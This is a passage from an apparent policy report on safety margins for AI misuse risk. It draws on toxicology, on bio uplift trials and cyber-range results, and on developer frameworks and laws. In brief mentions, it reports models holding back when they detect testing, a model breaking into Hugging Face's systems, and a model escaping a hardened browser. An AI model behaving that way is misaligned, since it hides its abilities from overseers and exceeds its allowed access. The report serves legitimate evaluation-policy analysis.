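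Fixed factors depend on the same thin data, only less visibly, so these problems are not a reason to return to them. A regulator who divides by 10 to allow for differences among people also assumes how much people vary, without writing the assumption down. It is better to treat a calculated coverage of 95% as a rough figure and show how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### Why regulators have been slow to adopt it

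In 2023, Nielsen and colleagues reported that most assessors still used the traditional method. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a consensus statement, recommended replacing traditional reference doses with doses tied to a stated risk. EPA still had no official probabilistic method when *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data in the derivation of an oral reference dose for HFPO-DA* appeared in 2026, although some of its scientists had tried the WHO framework on acrolein, an irritant gas.

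Difficulty is not a good explanation, because the spreadsheet version needs little beyond what an assessor already collects for a traditional limit, though Nielsen and colleagues recommend more training. Researchers have also scaled the method well beyond the 608 chemicals of 2018. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses and high-throughput screening data* uses probabilistic limits from a dataset that covers 10,145 substances.

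A more likely obstacle is that somebody has to choose the protection goal. With the WHO method, a regulator has to state publicly that up to 1 person in 100 might suffer a particular effect, and defend both that figure and the 5% chance of being wrong. A regulator who publishes a traditional reference dose can describe it as a dose without appreciable risk, even though it may well carry the same risk.

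Agencies may also see little to gain from switching when the two methods give similar limits. The 2026 paper on HFPO-DA, one of the GenX chemicals, calculated a traditional limit of 0.001 mg/kg/day and a probabilistic one of 0.0005. An agency could reasonably decide that a factor of two does not justify changing its procedure. The choice of method matters more when a limit is expensive to meet. A traditional reference dose does not estimate how many people would benefit from cutting exposure from twice the limit to the limit, so an agency cannot compare that benefit with the cost. A probabilistic calculation can provide that estimate, with a range around it.

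## What capability tests leave uncertain

To calculate a margin the way WHO/IPCS recommends, an assessor needs a measurement to start from and a distribution for each gap between that measurement and real harm. AI developers have plenty of test scores to start from and can list the gaps between a score and real misuse, but they mostly lack data on how wide those gaps are.

| Gap | Effect on how dangerous the model looks | State of the evidence |
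|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Smaller or larger | Anyone can calculate it from the number of people or attempts |
| Incomplete elicitation | Smaller | Scattered comparisons |
| Improvement after the test | Smaller | Some data on computing time and newer versions, little on fine-tuning by attackers |
| Test tasks easier or harder than real ones | Smaller or larger | One large laboratory trial, with older models |
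| Attackers unlike the participants | Smaller or larger | No direct measurement |
| Different behaviour in tests | Smaller, if the model holds back | An ordinary score does not reveal it |

### Small groups and few attempts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the 2025 trial that found the 2.53-fold uplift. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% ± 13% to the control group, 42% ± 11% to the group with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% to the group with Opus 4.

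According to the card, Anthropic also judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The result for Opus 4 was below both this level and the 5-fold threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

With groups this small, that was reasonable. If the control group's true average was 20% instead of 25%, the uplift was 3.15 times, and if it was 30%, the uplift was 2.1 times. The full uncertainty depends on what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

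√((13 ÷ 25)² ÷ 9 + (13 ÷ 63)² ÷ 9) ≈ 0.186

and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If the ± is already the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6. Either way it includes 2.8, and on the second reading it includes 5 as well.

The card also gives the upper reference point as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it is odd in the same way as the 5-fold figure, because the largest possible gain over a control group that scores 25% is 75 points.

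Tests without human participants are easier to repeat, but testers often run them only ten times or so. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

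A score of zero is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task if the test allowed only a few attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten in a row. An attacker who can make fifty attempts with the same model has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Similarly, a small toxicology study can miss a harmful effect, so its no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which it found no harm, may be too high.

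Sampling error can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. It is the easiest source of uncertainty to reduce, because testers can run more attempts. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### How hard the testers tried

Allowing more attempts also changes what a score means. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks. On either task, a score below 50% would count towards ruling out the capability threshold, a score above 80% would count towards concluding that the model had reached it, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 72% on the second task, using a measure that counts success in any of five attempts.

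Suppose, for simplicity, that every part of the task was equally hard and the attempts were independent. The success rate on a single attempt would then be

1 − (1 − 0.72)^(1/5) ≈ 22%

and the rate for ten attempts would be about 92%. The same model would fall in the lowest band with one attempt, the middle band with five and the highest band with ten. Real tasks have easy and hard parts, so the actual change would be smaller, but a threshold score means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts.

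The system card contains a more direct sign of incomplete elicitation. On the first virology task, Anthropic tested variants without safeguards, which should have shown the models at their most dangerous, but the finished versions with ordinary safety training scored higher. Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that testers see a model's best performance. Anthropic also ran the Sonnet 4 uplift trial with an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model.

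In uplift trials, the participants have to draw out the model's capabilities themselves, and they may do it badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on computer-based biology problems, novices using several leading models beat novices without AI on 7 of 8 benchmarks and beat experts on 3 of the 4 that had expert scores. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. For tasks of this kind, an uplift trial can therefore understate what an attacker would gain by handing the whole task to the model.

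Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and testers can't know how much they missed. They can only compare their results with those of a better method, if they find one later. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and if it holds back, the test will understate the danger.

### What happens after the test

Users keep finding better ways to use the model after testing ends. They can give it more computing time or connect it to new tools. If they have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can also fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples.

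Computing time is the easiest of these to study. The AI Security Institute plots progress on The Last Ones against the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model processes, up to 100 million. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is one-fortieth of the larger limit, so the estimate describes what models can do with relatively little computing time, and a well-funded attacker might get considerably more from them.

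Developers also improve the models themselves. After its April report, the AI Security Institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of the ranges the institute was then using. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, up from 3, and in 3 of 10 attempts at an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed. The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance on its own, but together with the successes on the harder range it looks like a real improvement. A test result for "Mythos Preview" therefore applied only to the version tested.

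Better tools could matter just as much in biology. In the laboratory trial described next, one of the models' main weaknesses was making errors when analysing genetic sequences. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who ran the trial, point to newer biology-specific systems that make fewer of these errors.

Fine-tuning by attackers is harder to assess, because none of these tests measured it. It matters most for models with openly available weights, since the developer can't take the weights back after finding a problem. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, and later tests found a narrower gap. All of these changes make a model more dangerous, so a test at release usually understates how dangerous it will become.

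### Written plans and laboratory work

Even a perfect score on a test does not show how closely the test resembles the real task. Anthropic's results for Opus 4 varied widely across kinds of tests.

| Test | Reference point | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written acquisition plan | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| First long virology task | Low below 50%, high above 80% | 83% |
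| Second long virology task | Low below 50%, high above 80% | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Virology questions with images | Experts average 22.1% | Above the experts |
| Designing DNA to evade screening | A workable design that also evades screening | Never did both |

An assessor would have judged the model safe by a wide margin from the weapons questions alone, but dangerous from the first virology task alone. Anthropic also considered the weapons questions unreliable because people graded them by hand. The image questions were too easy to be informative, since an earlier Claude model had already beaten the experts on them.

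Ho and Berg argue that closed-ended questions are much better for ruling out dangerous capabilities than for confirming them. A model that does badly on biology questions probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out most of the practical difficulties. Closed-ended questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

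Uplift trials are closer to reality, but few companies had run them. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial by Meta for its Llama 3 model. Participants in Anthropic's trial only had to write a plan, and the company calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real scenarios.

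*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested practical work instead. The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

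Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

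After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks to make the analysis more sensitive. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

This result makes a very large effect from AI unlikely for these models and these people, but a moderate one remains quite possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

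A modest effect on each task could also compound over a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 1.42⁵, or about 5.8. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the model-based estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. But only nine people finished those tasks, so compounding would have been very hard to detect.

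The two trials don't contradict each other, because 2.53 lies just inside both laboratory intervals. Still, there are good reasons to expect smaller gains in a laboratory than on paper. A grader can give a plan 63% even if it contains an error that would leave someone in a laboratory with nothing, and every participant in Anthropic's trial had at least one critical failure.

Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. In the laboratory trial's cloning task, the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that an expert might have caught. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right materials no more often.

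Some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows more clearly how to keep cells sterile or recognise healthy ones. But this barrier is easy to exaggerate, since more than half of the people without AI managed cell culture, which depends heavily on such skills.

Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. These conditions make success look easier than it would be for a real attacker. They also prevented the trial from measuring any help that AI might give with buying equipment or setting up a laboratory. The overall uplift might therefore be larger or smaller than the trial's estimate.

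### People who are not attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study people who, at best, have a similar education. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask other people for help.

Real attackers might work for years, recruit a trained biologist and care far more about succeeding. In these respects, the trial understates the danger. But many people who would like to cause mass harm have less education and patience than the trial's Boston students, who attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions. They also have to hide what they are doing.

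Skill with AI could matter too, though the evidence is mixed. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the trial, but 40% of those given access during it never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Yet participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. That could mean more use doesn't help, or that people who are struggling ask more questions.

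Anthropic's participants had only two days, so they differed even more from a patient attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. No one has directly measured the difference between volunteers and attackers, so such a model has no measured value to use for it. It is safer to assume that trials with novices understate what the most dangerous groups could do.

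### How quickly "it can't" expires

Cybersecurity tests can get closer to the real task, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same work as breaking into a real one. They also show how quickly a negative result can go out of date. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on the institute's hardest test range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

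OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If it had tested Sol on the range in July and concluded that OpenAI's models could not break into such a network, that conclusion would have been out of date within about four months.

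Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to the institute, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Some of the apparent jump between models could therefore come from testers failing to elicit everything the older model could do.

Other tests of the same two models show a smaller jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, reports that the average success rate on realistic attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, the average rose from 14% to 63% for the easy ones and from 17% to 39% for the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category.

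When an attack has many steps, gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden change from failure to success. If a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. Models can often retry a failed step, so the real relationship is less extreme, but a score that counts only complete attacks can still stay near zero until shortly before it becomes high. Counting completed steps gives more warning. In April, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to the AI Security Institute.

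The conditions of the Zero Energy test could have made the models look more or less dangerous than they are. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results therefore don't describe the public versions. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most company networks, with no real users or cloud systems to exploit. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around inside the network.

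The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model passes a test every time, the test can no longer show how much harder a task the model could complete. Building and securing Zero Energy took five months, and the models beat it the first time the institute used it. Good new tests may therefore take longer to build than they stay useful. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models at its highest level of cyber capability, and the institute's results support that rating.

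### Forecasts of the next model

A developer who wants a margin to last until the next test has to forecast how fast models will improve. The institute measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length that leading models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear at the time whether this was a new trend or a single jump, but the Astra results make a single jump look less likely.

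According to Constantin, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had also expected its newest test, Zero Energy, to last much longer than it did. Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

In the laboratory trial, the error went the other way. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) predicted that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They clearly overestimated how many people would finish, but their predicted uplift of 2.25 times might still be right, since the trial's interval extends to 2.62.

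Forecasters may underestimate how fast models improve at computer tasks and overestimate how quickly people can turn the models' help into physical results. If so, a cyber test result needs a larger allowance for improvement over the next few months than a trend line would give. The allowance is harder to set for biology because the best laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

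## How AI companies and laws now allow for uncertain capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies for deciding when a model needs stricter safeguards, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that bear on those decisions. None of these policies or laws currently specifies a numerical safety margin. They differ mainly in what happens when tests are inconclusive and in who has to be convinced.

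### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once specified a numerical safety buffer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in training efficiency. (If computing power triples and efficiency triples, effective compute rises ninefold.) Testers were supposed to set warning levels that a model would reach at one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous capability. Anthropic also had to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that just missed a warning level could therefore undergo a fourfold increase before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous capability.

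Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts

log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or about ten months. If progress doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, the buffer would last five months. The tests would come round faster too, so the buffer would still give a warning, but Anthropic would have half as long to build safeguards after receiving it.

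But nobody knew how to build such a test, because it requires predicting how a model's abilities will change with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review after the policy's first year found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had created much risk.

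In October 2024 it dropped the figure of six, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to doubt the figure, but toxicologists were equally unsure of their factor of 100 and kept it. A rough number at least lets outsiders check whether a company has applied it.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. If it couldn't, the stricter standard applied. It also had to put as much effort into elicitation as attackers probably would, and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results.

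Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, passed this test because Anthropic judged it sufficiently far below the weapons threshold that was later in doubt for Opus 4. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put its next most advanced model under the stricter ASL-3 standard, even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. The company wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to find faults that would take time to fix.

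That model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. The uplift trial described earlier was too close to settle the matter. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 and continued testing. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the thresholds of concern, so Anthropic left it under the ordinary standard.

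Anthropic raised its safeguards by only one level as a precaution. Its policy also required it to determine that any model released under ASL-3 did not need the next standard, ASL-4, and Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not. Under this rule, a developer can leave one threshold unresolved as long as it can rule out the one above.

The new safeguards were narrow, which made it easier for Anthropic to act without proof. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was trying to stop extended help with a weapons project, not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems. If these measures had proved unnecessary, they would have caused most users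 little inconvenience. The case for acting early would have been weaker if the only available safeguard had been to block all biology questions.

Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It had previously left open a return to the ordinary standard.

### Anthropic's policy now

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing their models. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.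 For novel weapons, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In them, it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and states whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Outside review is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

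The current text no longer contains the "sufficiently far below" rule. This matters for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the novel-weapons threshold with less confidence than it had for earlier models. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to argue that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold despite this uncertainty. Now it has to decide which side of the threshold the model is on and explain why.

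Anthropic handled a different threshold more cautiously in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to analyse the risk that a model might pursue its own goals. The company had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold, and it did so for Opus 4.6. That report concerned misbehaving models rather than misuse, but a developer could also let an easily observed fact trigger misuse safeguards, such as a model being more capable than its predecessor.

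### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

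OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It promises to take this into account but doesn't say how much margin to add. Testers decide in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs those scores with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before formally deciding whether it has.

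OpenAI has chosen to treat models with uncertain capabilities as dangerous, though none of this requires it to. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, and rated its biological capability High without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of the rating, OpenAI added refusals and expert review of suspicious requests, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI did the same for its next main model, gpt-5-thinking. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent rating as a practice for other developers to copy.

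A year later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent.

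By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In separate work with experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

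The precaution proved right in this case, and waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But the framework gave little guidance on what to do. It had no safeguards standard for Critical models, and OpenAI had expected in 2025 to update it before any model reached that level. The company was still planning the update on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so it worked out much of the standard while applying it. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, though partly because, in a separate incident, another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

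### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a safety margin into its tests. For each dangerous capability, it defines a critical capability level and sets a lower alert threshold on its "early warning evaluations". A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Under the first version, published in 2024, DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions refer to regular testing instead, and allow DeepMind to test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress makes the safety margin too small.

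In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google sped up its work on safeguards in response. Such an alert gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level, whereas Anthropic's 2025 rule put the stricter safeguards in place at once. Google's approach works well if models improve at the expected rate, but a sudden jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range could use up all of that time between two tests.

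### The EU's required margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on severe risks, which is unusual because it explicitly requires a safety margin.

Under Measure 4.1, a developer defines tiers of risk for each danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of:

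- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the test;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- safeguards that users might get round or switch off.

The last item goes beyond the company buffers, which cover only capability. Including the past accuracy of assessments is also useful, because it gives developers a reason to track how often a model they had judged safe proved more capable than they thought.

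If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again before going ahead. Measure 7.2 requires a report to the EU's AI Office that justifies the decision, details the margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Developers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". They also choose their own tiers, so a large margin doesn't necessarily mean a cautious decision. Suppose one developer sets its tier at a test score of 60 with a margin of 10, and another sets its tier at 90 with a margin of 20. The second has twice the margin but doesn't act until the model scores 70, while the first acts at 50. The AI Office can therefore compare margins only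 if it also looks at the tiers.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these duties explain which models and companies the law covers but don't specify how large a margin should be. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, including with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that reports no margin at all is clearly departing from the Code, but it would be much harder to show that a reported margin is too small.

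### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they choose safeguards in response. They must follow this framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The Act doesn't require them to add a safety margin for uncertain capability. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

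New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar as amended. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged whether a developer had been cautious enough, but the amendments removed the ban.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in all three places. The state laws mostly turn a company's promises into duties. A company that promises a margin has to keep that margin, but if it promises only to use its judgment, it is hard to show that it broke the promise.

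| Rule | What triggers stricter safeguards | Who must show what | Size of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–24 | Model reaches a warning level | Anthropic tests for it | 6× effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Threshold reached, or model not shown to be far enough below it | Anthropic must show the distance | "Sufficiently far" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic explains the remaining risk | None |
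| OpenAI | OpenAI judges that a model has reached High or Critical | OpenAI must find its safeguards sufficient | None, but tests count as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold starts preparations | DeepMind tests for it | Set separately for each test |
| EU Code | Risk unacceptable once the margin is included | Developer justifies its decision to the AI Office | Required, but no size given |
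| California and New York | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Developer must publish its framework and follow it | None |

### Too loose or too strict

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the framework an improvement but "totally inadequate", especially for risks from misaligned models. One complaint is that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little. The complaint is fair, because the framework sets what toxicologists would call a rough protection goal but no coverage, meaning how confident OpenAI must be that the goal is met.

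OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power as a goal, and argues that AI developers can't yet match that rigour because new abilities emerge too unpredictably. This explains why OpenAI can't calculate its confidence precisely, but the company could still state a rough figure and the assumptions behind it, as WHO/IPCS advises toxicologists to do when data are thin.

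Rules that rely on judgment also depend on who makes the judgments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The team's status matters more to outsiders because the framework leaves some decisions to the company's discretion.

Anthropic makes the main argument that the rules were too strict. Its early policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. It has promised to delay its most capable models only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards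 if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

The argument has some force for a pause, which is expensive and which a rival can exploit, but much less for misuse safeguards that affect a small share of requests. It also gives a company no reason to be vague about how far below a threshold it thinks its model is, since a rival gains little from knowing this.

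Anthropic also objected to its original rules because tests fixed in advance can be overly conservative compared with the real threshold of concern. Such tests can miss new dangers too, so this objection supports updating the tests more than it supports a smaller margin.

In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter worry more narrowly that it will cover too many developers. They wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and by some estimates hundreds of models will soon pass that threshold. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one, so that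 developers whose models are well behind the leaders don't have to justify a safety margin against dangers those models can't pose.

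## Which parts of the toxicological method fit AI misuse

Developers who follow the EU's Code have to work out for themselves how to calculate a safety margin. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers often look to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance for lessons on safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers among the tools that AI developers could borrow from such industries, but warns that adapting these tools to AI can be difficult. The comparison with toxicology below, including its calculations, is this report's inference from the two fields, not a finding of these works.

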